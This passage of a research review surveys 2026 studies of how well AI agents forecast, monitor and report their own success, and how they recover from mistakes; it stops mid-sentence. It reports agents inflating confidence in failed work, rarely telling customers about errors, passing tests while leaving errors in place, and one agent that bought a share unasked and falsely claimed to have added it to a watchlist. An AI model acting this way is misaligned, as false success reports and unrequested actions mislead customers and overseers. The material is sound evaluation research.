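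Barkan and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to accepting fewer contracts, because AUROC hardly changed. They are right, but accepting fewer contracts at random would have earned nothing, since half of them would still fail. The models must already have had some ability to rank the contracts, which their overconfidence had kept them from using. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance of success to 50 contracts, of which 35 are solvable, and 70% to another 50, of which 15 are solvable. If it accepts every contract above 50%, it takes all 100 and breaks even. If it raises the threshold to 80% without changing its forecasts, it takes only the first 50 and earns $20.

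The models' decisions were sensible given their forecasts, but the forecasts were weak. For each model, a simple threshold on its stated confidence predicted nearly all of its choices, and the models were somewhat cautious about risking a loss. This is encouraging for a company that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which tasks to attempt, because it can correct a threshold without retraining the model. But the contracts were probably easier to sort than real work, because they excluded every problem that only some models could solve. A model could therefore do well by recognising problems that are hard for models in general.

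### Forecasts of running time

Agents tend to expect success too often, but they also overestimate how long the work will take. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 blog post, describes a test of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Fable's forecasts were about 3 times the actual running time, and Sol's were about 7 times. The errors were worst on short tasks, while some forecasts for tasks lasting several hours were close to right.

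An earlier test in the same post suggests why. It used ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, so it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 looked very poorly calibrated because it predicted an average of 72 minutes and took 17.5.

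Neither model's forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones very well. When one task took ten times as long as another, Opus 4.8's forecast for it was only about 1.7 times as long, and GPT-5.5's about 1.5 times. Opus 4.8 happened to work for about as long as its usual forecast.

On ProgramBench, the newer models Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no better calibrated after reading the documentation or trying out the program, and Sol only predicted longer running times. Sol stopped work after about half an hour almost regardless of the task, so a forecast of 30 minutes every time would probably have been more accurate than its own forecasts. Forecasting is difficult partly because the scaffold affects running time. GPT-5.6 takes about two and a half times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex but gives the same forecast in both, so the forecast can't be right in both.

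Estimates made after the work were much better, because the record of a run is full of timestamps from files and test reports. These estimates were almost always right when the agent could also consult a clock. The error doubled when the researchers removed every reference to time from a reconstructed record. Developers who need an agent to meet a deadline should therefore give it a clock.

### During the run

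In the February 2026 study, confidence fell as the work progressed on 71% of tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% to 17% between the first and last checks. Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points throughout, so a company could not have relied on the decline to identify failing runs and stop them early.

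Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so a rule that stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped successful runs a little more often than failing ones. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64 by the halfway point, but the rise could easily be chance. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, and another of its scores, based on the same 22 successes, has an interval from 0.43 to 0.70.

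Barkan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their third experiment. Ten model configurations attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after every call it estimated the chance that it would fix the problem. The researchers told it they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task. All the Claude Sonnet models still became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

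The Sonnet models' confidence at first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so AUROC improved over the first few steps. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they failed too, and AUROC fell below its starting value. For most of the OpenAI models, AUROC improved as they worked. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is who made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, partway through its conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026), which found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it tested, argues that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. That would explain why confidence rose in the working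 agents and fell in the separate assessors. It can't explain all overconfidence, because the reviewers of finished code in Kaddour and colleagues' study were still far too confident even though they hadn't written it.

The prompts also differed. The separate assessors were told to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which invites criticism. The working agents got a status update and a request for a percentage. The tasks may matter too, because a half-finished change to four files probably looks less promising than a half-finished small repair. The two studies also had no models in common. To find the cause, researchers would need to have the working agent and a separate assessor rate the same runs with the same prompt, which neither study did.

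A third study, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026), makes the first explanation less convincing. It tested five open models on hard research questions, most of which required long web searches. As in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent stated its confidence with every tool call, but here average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. About 31% of these runs succeeded. Working agents therefore don't always grow more confident, and the kind of task probably matters as much as who is judging.

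Li and colleagues also measured when confidence becomes informative during a run. Their measures included several based on the probabilities of the generated words. No measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. The AUROC for stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at the final step. Combining the measures didn't produce an earlier warning.

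The researchers attribute this to path switching, or abandoning one line of search for another. One question asked for a school headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%, but it abandoned that search and looked for Nobel laureates instead. It then combined the two clues, and its confidence had fallen to 55% just before it found the right man.

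Switches of this kind appeared in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, the benchmark the example comes from, with more than eight per run on average. Confidence had almost no correlation with the eventual result before the last switch (below 0.15), but a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The timing supports the explanation, but the correlation might also rise because the last switch usually comes shortly before the agent finds an answer or runs out of ideas, and either event would make the outcome easier to judge.

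Early signals were better on tasks where the agent's work leaves lasting changes. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that a command that alters files commits the agent to a course, so its confidence at that point refers to work that will still count at the end. Agents did switch direction less often on Terminal-Bench. However, Kaddour and colleagues found near-chance scores halfway through coding tasks, which also involve lasting changes. The separate assessor may explain the difference.

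A good score halfway through may also reflect only how hard the tasks are, because the AUROC figures in all three studies compare runs of different tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), an October paper on coding agents, compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. Even a separately trained predictor that read the first 20,000 tokens of each run scored 0.50, no better than chance. Hathidara likewise found that an agent trained to state its confidence much more easily learned to recognise tasks it would fail than attempts that would fail. For now, early confidence is better suited to deciding which tasks to give an agent than which attempts to restart.

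Agents also misjudge what it will take to finish. In *BAGEN*, published in June, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to give upper and lower limits for the budget they still needed at each step, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. This is compatible with the overlong time forecasts, because an agent can overestimate how many minutes its work will take and still underestimate how much more work a failing task needs.

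### After the run

In the February 2026 study, judging finished work was no easier than the other forecasts, though it should have been the easiest because only the work's correctness was still uncertain. The reviewers put the chance of success at 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, which was 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58.

Across all the models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or above, while only 11% of those for solved tasks put it below 30%. An engineer who relied on these reviews would seldom have rejected good code outright but would often have accepted code that didn't work.

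In overall accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, all the forecasts made before or after the run scored below the 0.75 that an agent gets by always stating 50%. Claude came closest, with 0.74 when the prompt told it to find bugs.

Favouritism towards their own work can't be the main reason models rate code too highly. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's code on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own code 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also preferred GPT's code, giving it 91% and its own 72%. All four averages were too high, including those for the other model's code.

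#### Prompts to find bugs

An ordinary reviewer estimated the probability that the code was correct. In another version of the test, the reviewer was prompted to look for problems before giving its estimate. One task required an identifier to appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The finished code added one line that handled the identifier like similar ones, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. With the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

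Across the 100 tasks, this prompt gave the best calibration for all three models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23.

The reviewers could have become better calibrated without finding the bugs that mattered. If a reviewer just lowered every estimate by 12 points, calibration would improve, because most of the code doesn't work. But AUROC would stay the same, and an engineer would learn nothing new about which code to check.

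GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the code worked, with an average drop of 11 points for code that worked and 12 points for code that didn't. A company could improve calibration more easily by rescaling the ordinary estimates, which worked far better for GPT.

For the other two models, the prompt may have helped distinguish failures from successes. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and only 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so a larger test could show that the prompt only makes reviewers more pessimistic.

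#### Why other studies found better forecasts

Li and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.85 at the final step is far better than anything in the February 2026 study. On their research questions, flagging every run with final confidence below 80% would have caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged runs would have been failures. Research questions may be easier to judge because an agent can check a name against each clue in the question and can usually tell when it has found no answer.

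But final confidence was also informative on Terminal-Bench, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87. The agents there had run commands and seen the output. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had read-only access, which stopped them from looking at the hidden tests but also meant they had to judge the code by reading it. Being able to run commands may well be the most important difference. This would also fit Barkan and colleagues' finding that several Sonnet models ranked their results much better when asked to reflect after submitting them.

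A model may sometimes contain information about whether it is likely to fail that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026) reports that predictors using a model's internal activity outperformed those using its output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and environment.

### Faulty grading and overconfidence

Faulty grading could account for part of the apparent overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro, as on τ-bench. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated checks with a final human judgment flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a panel of experienced engineers flagged 34.1%. Many of the broken tasks have tests that require details the instructions never mention, so correct code can fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation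 to use the benchmark.

The overconfidence result would be weakest if every broken task was a success graded as a failure. Counting every broken task as a success therefore gives an upper limit on how often each agent really succeeded.

| | Stated after the run | Graded success | Upper limit, 30% broken | Upper limit, 34% broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% | 56% |
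| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% | 61% |

Even then, at the 30% estimate, the actual rates are below the claimed rates. At the engineers' figure, Claude's gap disappears. A random sample of 100 tasks could also contain a few more broken ones than the benchmark as a whole, so this calculation alone doesn't establish that Claude was overconfident. Gemini's gap is too large for faulty grading to explain. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, in which between 15% and 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Those figures would leave larger gaps for all three models.

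The worst case is also very unlikely, because it requires the agent to have written correct code for every broken task and failed every time. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken ones, so agents do pass some broken tasks. Leaving the broken tasks out is a more natural adjustment. Even if the three agents failed all of them, their success rates on the remaining 70 would be 50%, 31% and 39%, still well below what they claimed overall.

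Other grading errors hide overconfidence instead. The engineers found that weak tests, which can pass an incomplete solution, were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. When incomplete or copied solutions pass, the graded success rate rises and an overconfident agent looks less overconfident than it is.

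Faulty grading is a bigger problem for the claim that agents can't rank their results. If some graded failures are really successes, part of the AUROC comes from comparing successes with other successes, which gives 0.5 on average. In the worst case, 30 of GPT's 65 graded failures were successes. Its true AUROC would then be about 0.65 after the run, rather than 0.58, and about 0.72 before the run, rather than 0.62, assuming that the misgraded successes had the same spread of confidence as the others. The low scores in this study may therefore understate how well the agents could tell success from failure.

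Barkan and colleagues' third experiment has a similar weakness, because OpenAI had earlier found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified too. The best evidence of overconfidence comes from outside these two benchmarks. The models were also overconfident on BigCodeBench, and the agents in Li and colleagues' study ended with 65% confidence on research questions they mostly got wrong.

### Newer models and underconfidence

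Overconfidence can shrink just because accuracy rises, as it did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best score on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so any drop in overconfidence in the few results on models from mid-2026 may reflect only higher accuracy.

Most of the predictions come from the ProgramBench tests, which *AgentTime* (October 2026) also reports. The agents predicted their score from 0 to 100, not their chance of complete success. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and often predicted scores near 80 even when their programs scored much lower. Of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its scores by about 7 points, but on several runs it predicted a score in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50. Opus 5 underestimated its scores by 11 to 15 points.

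Opus 5's apparent break with the usual pattern may partly reflect its high average score of 96.8%. It couldn't have overrated itself by more than about 3 points on average, and guessing 85 every time would have produced the underconfidence that the researchers saw. The researchers also changed how they asked for self-assessments. The older models printed a score at the end of their work, "from your own sense of effort", while the newer ones answered a separate question about how well they had done. Without a test of the same model with both questions, it is unclear how much of the change comes from the model.

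The most telling case is a task on which Opus 5 and Sol both did badly: rebuilding PHP, the software that runs programs written in the PHP language. Both models recognised that the work had gone worse than usual but still rated it at around 70, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

The Princeton group had found Claude Opus 4.7 underconfident on GAIA, so Opus 5 is not the only exception. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes another kind of underconfidence from May 2026. A forecasting agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It multiplied primary turnout by the usual ratio and got 1.34 million, but then dismissed the ratio as unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In another case, the agent identified how the UN Security Council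 would soon adopt a ceasefire resolution, but gave it an 8% chance.

These forecasts were about world events, so they don't contradict the finding that agents overestimate their own success. They show that a stated probability can conflict with the analysis before it, in which case the analysis may be the better guide. How common this is remains unknown. Schwarz's examples come from 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's worst forecasts would include many unlikely events that happened. One of the four examples is arguably overconfidence, since the agent gave an 85% chance to a fall in the Argentine peso that didn't occur. To measure underconfidence, researchers would have to take all the events the agent gave about a 10% chance and check whether clearly more than a tenth of them happened.

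## Whether agents correct their errors, ask for help and report failure

An agent that doesn't foresee a mistake may still recover from it. Recovery means noticing an error during a run, correcting it or limiting its effects, and then completing the task or stopping safely.

Suppose a customer has two bookings with the airline, one to Denver and one to Boston, and asks for a refund on the Denver one. The agent refunds the Boston one by mistake. The refund tool reports success, because the booking exists and the payment went through. To recover, the agent has to do five things:

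- Notice the error, perhaps because a later lookup shows that the Denver booking is still unrefunded.
- Find the cause, which is that it took the first booking from a list of two.
- Judge whether the error can be undone. The airline may be able to stop a refund for an hour, but not after the bank has paid it out.
- Correct the error without new damage. The agent has to stop the Boston refund and issue the Denver one without also cancelling the customer's seat to Boston.
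- Tell the customer, who may already have seen a message about the wrong booking.

If the agent issues the Denver refund and leaves the Boston one in place, the customer has what they asked for, but the airline has paid twice. A test that checks only the Denver refund would count the run as a success.

### Tool faults and the agent's own mistakes

Tool faults are usually obvious. When the booking system is down, the tool returns an error message or times out, and the agent can try again. The agent's own mistakes often produce no error message, because the software did exactly what the agent requested.

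The fault test in the Princeton study covers only tool faults. Rabanser and colleagues gave every tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Their text describes the agent retrying a failed call, but in their published pseudocode the retries happen in a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and the tool. The wrapper makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, and it passes the fault on to the agent only if all three fail. The share of calls in which the agent meets a fault is therefore

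$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or 2.1%, assuming that the code the group ran matches the pseudocode. A run with ten tool calls would have only a 19% chance of containing even one such fault. If the agent then repeated the call, it would work 98% of the time.

Nine in ten of the injected faults were obvious failures, such as timeouts, server errors and lost connections. Incomplete responses, which are harder to spot, made up 5%, and an agent would get one about once in a thousand calls. The near-perfect scores on this test show that agents can work through brief outages, but they are almost no evidence about whether an agent would notice that it had refunded the wrong booking.

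### How often agents recover without help

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied mistakes that agents made on their own. They collected 1,259 recorded runs in which agents operated desktop applications and websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every mark. The agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors found, or 52%, without outside help.

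| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Resolved without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 273 | 201 | 33% |

In one run, an agent searching for a flight on Delta's website clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at the next step and reopened the site three steps later.

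Most recoveries were this quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the websites, although the slowest took 78. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time they needed to repair it varied much more. In about a quarter of the recoveries, the researchers could not identify any moment of recognition. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product.

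Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and resolved a larger share of them. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 44%. The lower figure for websites is not comparable because it comes from a different model and scaffold. The website records also lacked screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence to confirm recoveries.

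Duan and colleagues argue that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. They paired each resolved error with every later error in the same run. Agents resolved the later error in 76% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% of pairs where the types differed.

The 76% has a simpler explanation than learning. An agent that has just corrected text in the wrong field can evidently correct that kind of mistake in that application, so it will probably correct the next one too. A fair test of learning would compare how often agents correct these later errors with how often they correct equally difficult first errors. The 47.5% is slightly below the 52% for all errors, so the data show no general benefit from earlier recoveries. In each of the 200 same-type pairs, the agent had also repeated a kind of mistake it had already corrected.

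The evidence that agents also get faster at recovering is no stronger. When agents resolved both errors in a pair of the same type, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79% of cases. That figure includes ties, which must be common because a typical recovery takes two steps.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they resolved every error, 18% of those on which they resolved some and 21% of those on which they resolved none. Hard tasks may cause both unresolved errors and failed runs, so these figures don't measure how much fixing an error helps. But they suggest that fixing only some errors is of little use.

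### Errors that look like successes

Text typed into the wrong field is visible in the next screenshot, but a refund on the wrong booking produces only a success message. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, concentrated on errors of this second kind, which change stored data. Ten open models attempted tasks in three simulated environments:

- τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which agents serve customers of a phone company and a bank
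- BFCL, in which a script issues a series of requests and no customer replies
- AppWorld, a set of personal applications that agents operate by writing code.

The researchers searched 4,568 runs for changes that departed from the reference solution, and selected 129 errors by a fixed procedure. They saved the state of the environment right after each error, along with everything the agent had seen, so other models could take over from the same point. In most cases, a model therefore had to deal with another model's mistake.

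Before testing any model, the researchers checked whether each error was fixable. They fixed 57 of the errors through permitted actions and proved from the environment's code that no sequence of permitted actions could fix another 15. Whether the remaining 57 were fixable was unknown.

Each model then faced every error with four levels of help: no help, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, information about which action it was, or a repair plan. The plan described what the action had changed, how to undo it, if known, and when to involve the customer.

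A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. On τ²-bench, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error, follow company policy and make no false claims.

| Model | Corrected, unaided | Complete recovery, unaided | Corrected, with plan | Complete recovery, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
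| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

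The two OpenAI models whose names start with "GPT" did not attempt the AppWorld errors, which were particularly hard for the other models, so the GPT models' lead is somewhat exaggerated.

These percentages are a harsh summary of what agents can do. They include the errors that nobody can fix, and most of the models are small or fairly old. The researchers also switched extended reasoning off or set it low for many of them. The most informative results come from the 18 τ²-bench errors with a known fix, on which Dokme and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol three times each:

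| Out of 54 runs | Unaided | Notice | Location | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, corrected | 0 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5, complete recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, corrected | 27 | 33 | 38 | 49 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | 20 | 27 | 32 | 44 |

GPT-6.1-sol corrected half of the errors without help. Telling it that there was a mistake, where the mistake was and how to undo it each raised that share. GPT-5.5 corrected almost nothing until it was given a plan for undoing the error, even when it knew exactly which action was wrong, so noticing the error was not its main difficulty. The same was true of the other eleven models in the main study, none of which corrected any τ²-bench errors without a plan.

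The plan may help partly because it is an instruction, while the notice only mentions a mistake. Testing a notice with "please fix it" added would show how much of the gain comes from the request and how much from the repair details.

GPT-6.1-sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 is striking, but the evidence for it comes from a narrow set of errors. All 18 came from 14 telecom tasks, and 17 consisted of acting on the wrong item, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. On the 19 fixable BFCL errors, knowing about the error didn't help GPT-6.1-sol either. It corrected the error in 14 of 57 runs unaided, 12 when told there was an error, 11 when told where it was, and 42 when given a plan.

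Five open models also tried to correct 24 errors in retail and airline customer service. On the airline errors whose correction the researchers could measure, the models made no correct repair in 25 runs at any level of help, including being given the plan. These runs covered only five different errors, and the test included no leading commercial model.

Differences in the errors and the models help explain why the recovery rate was 52% in Duan and colleagues' data but averaged 2% for unaided models in SecondChance. Many of the desktop and website errors in Duan and colleagues' data visibly blocked the agent's progress, and some needed no repair because the agent only had to stop wasting time. The errors in SecondChance had changed a record and left the agent free to carry on. An airline can expect its agent to recover fairly often from a misplaced click, but much less often from issuing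 a valid refund on the wrong booking.

### Errors that cannot be undone and repairs that fail

No model corrected any of the 15 errors that the researchers had proved impossible to fix, which supports the proofs. One of these errors occurred when a customer asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it bought a share instead and told the customer that the stock was on the list. The error could not be fixed because the trading system could cancel the order but not delete it.

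This is a strict standard of repair, because a customer would probably be content with a cancelled order even if a record of it remained. "Impossible to fix" in SecondChance means that the data can't return to their correct values, but the agent may still be able to limit the harm.

Dokme and colleagues examined how long errors stayed fixable in 30 BFCL runs. In 14 runs, the error could still be repaired at the end. In nine, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so even an agent that noticed its error immediately could not have fixed it. The remaining seven were unclear. The researchers found no run in which they could show that an error stayed fixable for a few steps and then became unfixable.

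Repairs can also cause harm. In four of the 25 AppWorld runs in which a model with a plan corrected the error, the model damaged other protected data. Some models that never corrected the error kept changing the affected account, for example by enabling roaming again on the wrong line or buying data for it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of its runs on fixable τ²-bench errors.

Agents sometimes undo a correct repair. In BFCL, the agent corrected the error at some point in 84 runs with a plan, and it later undid the correction in 13 of them. Even when the researchers made the correction and let the model continue from there, the model undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. An airline therefore can't assume the problem is solved when an employee reverses a refund and hands the conversation back to the agent.

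### Completing the task without repairing the error

Standard scoring can miss whether agents correct their errors, ask for help or report failure. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's original test had left the error in place. In some of these, the agent completed the task but a duplicate payment remained. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-5.5 passed the original test in 36 of its 54 unaided runs without correcting any errors.

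An agent can also correct an error without fully recovering from it. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected the error in 34 of 54 runs on the same tasks but never achieved a complete recovery. In the main study, it corrected ten τ²-bench errors but left the customer's request unfulfilled each time.

In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) found a similar gap between finishing a task and handling its errors well. Their benchmark covers tasks in which some subtasks can run in parallel and others have to wait for earlier results. The agent sees its earlier plan and the latest tool results, with errors in one or both, and has to explain what went wrong and write a new plan. Some of the 10,626 cases come from real runs, and the researchers made others by inserting errors into correct ones.

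They score the result on 15 criteria, five for the structure of the plan, five for the diagnosis and five for the new strategy. Another language model scores most of the criteria, and its scores matched those of human annotators about 81% of the time. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the harder cases, in which errors have spread over several rounds.

| | Structure | Diagnosis | Replanning | Tasks completed |
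|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 76 | 54 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 71 | 71 | 57 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 81 | 42 | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 40 | 25 | 89% |

All four models complete about nine tasks in ten, although GPT-4o mini's diagnoses are poor and its replanning is worse. A model can still finish a task despite these weaknesses because it has spare rounds in which to try again. One replanning criterion divides the minimum number of rounds a task needs by the number taken. Results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, imply that its successful runs took roughly two and a half times as many rounds as necessary. A language model simulated the tools, and it may also have been more forgiving than real software.

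The leading models are weaker at replanning than at diagnosis. GPT-5.2 has the best diagnosis score of the four but ranks third for replanning, which fits the SecondChance result that agents often fail to fix an error even when they know where it is. Silent errors are again the hardest to find. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 84 for diagnosing a wrong parameter on the easier cases but 69 for diagnosing a redundant tool call, because a redundant call returns a normal result.

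High completion rates in a simulation are a poor guide to how well an agent will do work that changes records, because an unnecessary call in a simulation only wastes time. An airline agent can look up a booking twice and waste only a second, but issuing a refund twice loses the airline money.

### Telling the customer and asking first

Most models in SecondChance rarely disclosed the errors. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the mistake in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model in the main study did so in more than 6%, even though the model had received a notice of the mistake in two thirds of these runs.

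With a plan, five other models told the customer about the error in 61% to 67% of runs. This mostly shows that they followed instructions, because the plan included an instruction to explain the error. Some admitted the error without fixing it. For example, gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61% of runs but corrected nothing. A language model identified these admissions from the agents' messages, and no person checked that part of its work.

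Companies may also want an agent to ask before making a repair. Dokme and colleagues don't require this, on the grounds that the repair only restores the customer's own data and asking takes an extra turn. But they report how many complete recoveries would still count if the agent had to explain the error and get the customer's agreement first. GPT-6.1-sol would keep 9 of its 20 unaided recoveries, 7 of 27 with a notice and 2 of 32 with the location. With the plan, which told it to ask, it would keep 43 of 44.

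GPT-6.1-sol can ask for permission but usually doesn't unless told to. In the main study, its complete recoveries took a median of 15 model calls with a plan and 11 without one. Acting first seems reasonable for a phone setting that the agent can switch back in a second. But reversing a refund takes money back from the customer, so getting their agreement first is worth a few extra messages.

If the airline agent had first asked which of the two bookings the customer meant, it would not have made the wrong refund. SecondChance starts after the mistake, so it doesn't test whether agents ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

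Transferring the customer to a person is another way of asking for help, but it works well only if the agent explains what remains to be done. Under the stricter standard of consent, there were 64 reviewed runs in which the agent corrected the error, left the customer's request unfinished and acknowledged this in some way. In 30 of them, the agent acknowledged it only by some means other than a clear final message, usually by transferring the customer to a human employee. That employee would have had to work out the situation from the conversation.

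False reports of success may be worse than silence, because they give the customer a reason to stop checking. One example is the agent that bought a share but reported adding it to the watchlist. Such claims seem rare when the agent has actually fixed its error. Dokme and colleagues reviewed 279 retail and airline runs from τ²-bench in which a model had corrected the error, and rejected only six for any reason, including false claims. The review did not cover runs that left the error in place, so SecondChance gives no rate for the more dangerous case, in which an agent leaves an error uncorrected and reports success.

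### When to wait and when to step in

If an agent often resolves its own errors, stepping in every time wastes effort and may interrupt a repair already under way. Suppose an intervention costs c and always works, and that waiting costs an extra d if the agent fails to recover. If r is the chance that the agent will recover by itself, waiting is cheaper when

$$d < c \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The desktop agents resolved 55% of their errors. At that rate, if an employee's help costs $5, it is worth waiting to see whether the agent fixes an error itself as long as the delay would cost less than about $6 if it fails.

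Waiting for the agent to recover soon becomes less worthwhile. Half of the desktop recoveries came within two steps, so by then the agent has corrected about 27 of every 100 errors. It will correct another 28 of the remaining 73, which means the chance of recovery has dropped to about 38%, and waiting longer makes sense only if the delay would cost less than about $3. A simple rule would be to give the agent two or three steps and then help.

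Duan and colleagues try to improve on an average by predicting whether a particular error will resolve itself. Their system, ReCoF, takes as input the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. One part is trained on the outcomes of past errors, and in another, a language model rates how difficult this error will be for the agent. ReCoF combines the two results, taking into account which model the agent uses.

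On 238 errors from tasks it had not seen, ReCoF identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not resolve, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for Kimi K2.5. About 70% of its warnings were correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF's predictions were 76.5% accurate, compared with 76.2% for asking a language model to predict the outcome. For Kimi K2.5, ReCoF was 77% accurate, while asking a language model was 67% accurate, the same as assuming that the model would resolve every error.

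ReCoF starts from an error that the annotators had already found by reading the complete run. A company using ReCoF would first need a way to detect errors as they happen, and that detector's false alarms and missed errors would add to ReCoF's own. Duan and colleagues also carried out no interventions, so they could not test whether following ReCoF's advice leads to more completed tasks than always helping or always waiting.

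When an action is irreversible, a check is useful only if it comes before the agent acts. If a bank pays out a refund at once, waiting may cost the whole refund, and the nine BFCL errors that became permanent immediately left no time to step in.

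## Improving reliability without retraining the model

A company that uses a model through a standard interface can't change the model, but it can change the scaffold. It can run a task several times, add instructions at risky moments, or check an action before the agent carries it out. Some of these methods make outcomes more consistent across runs and some help detect failures, while others only raise accuracy or cut costs.

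### Repeated runs and majority votes

The simplest method is to run the agent an odd number of times and use the most common answer. For a yes-or-no decision such as a refund, if each of k independent runs is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

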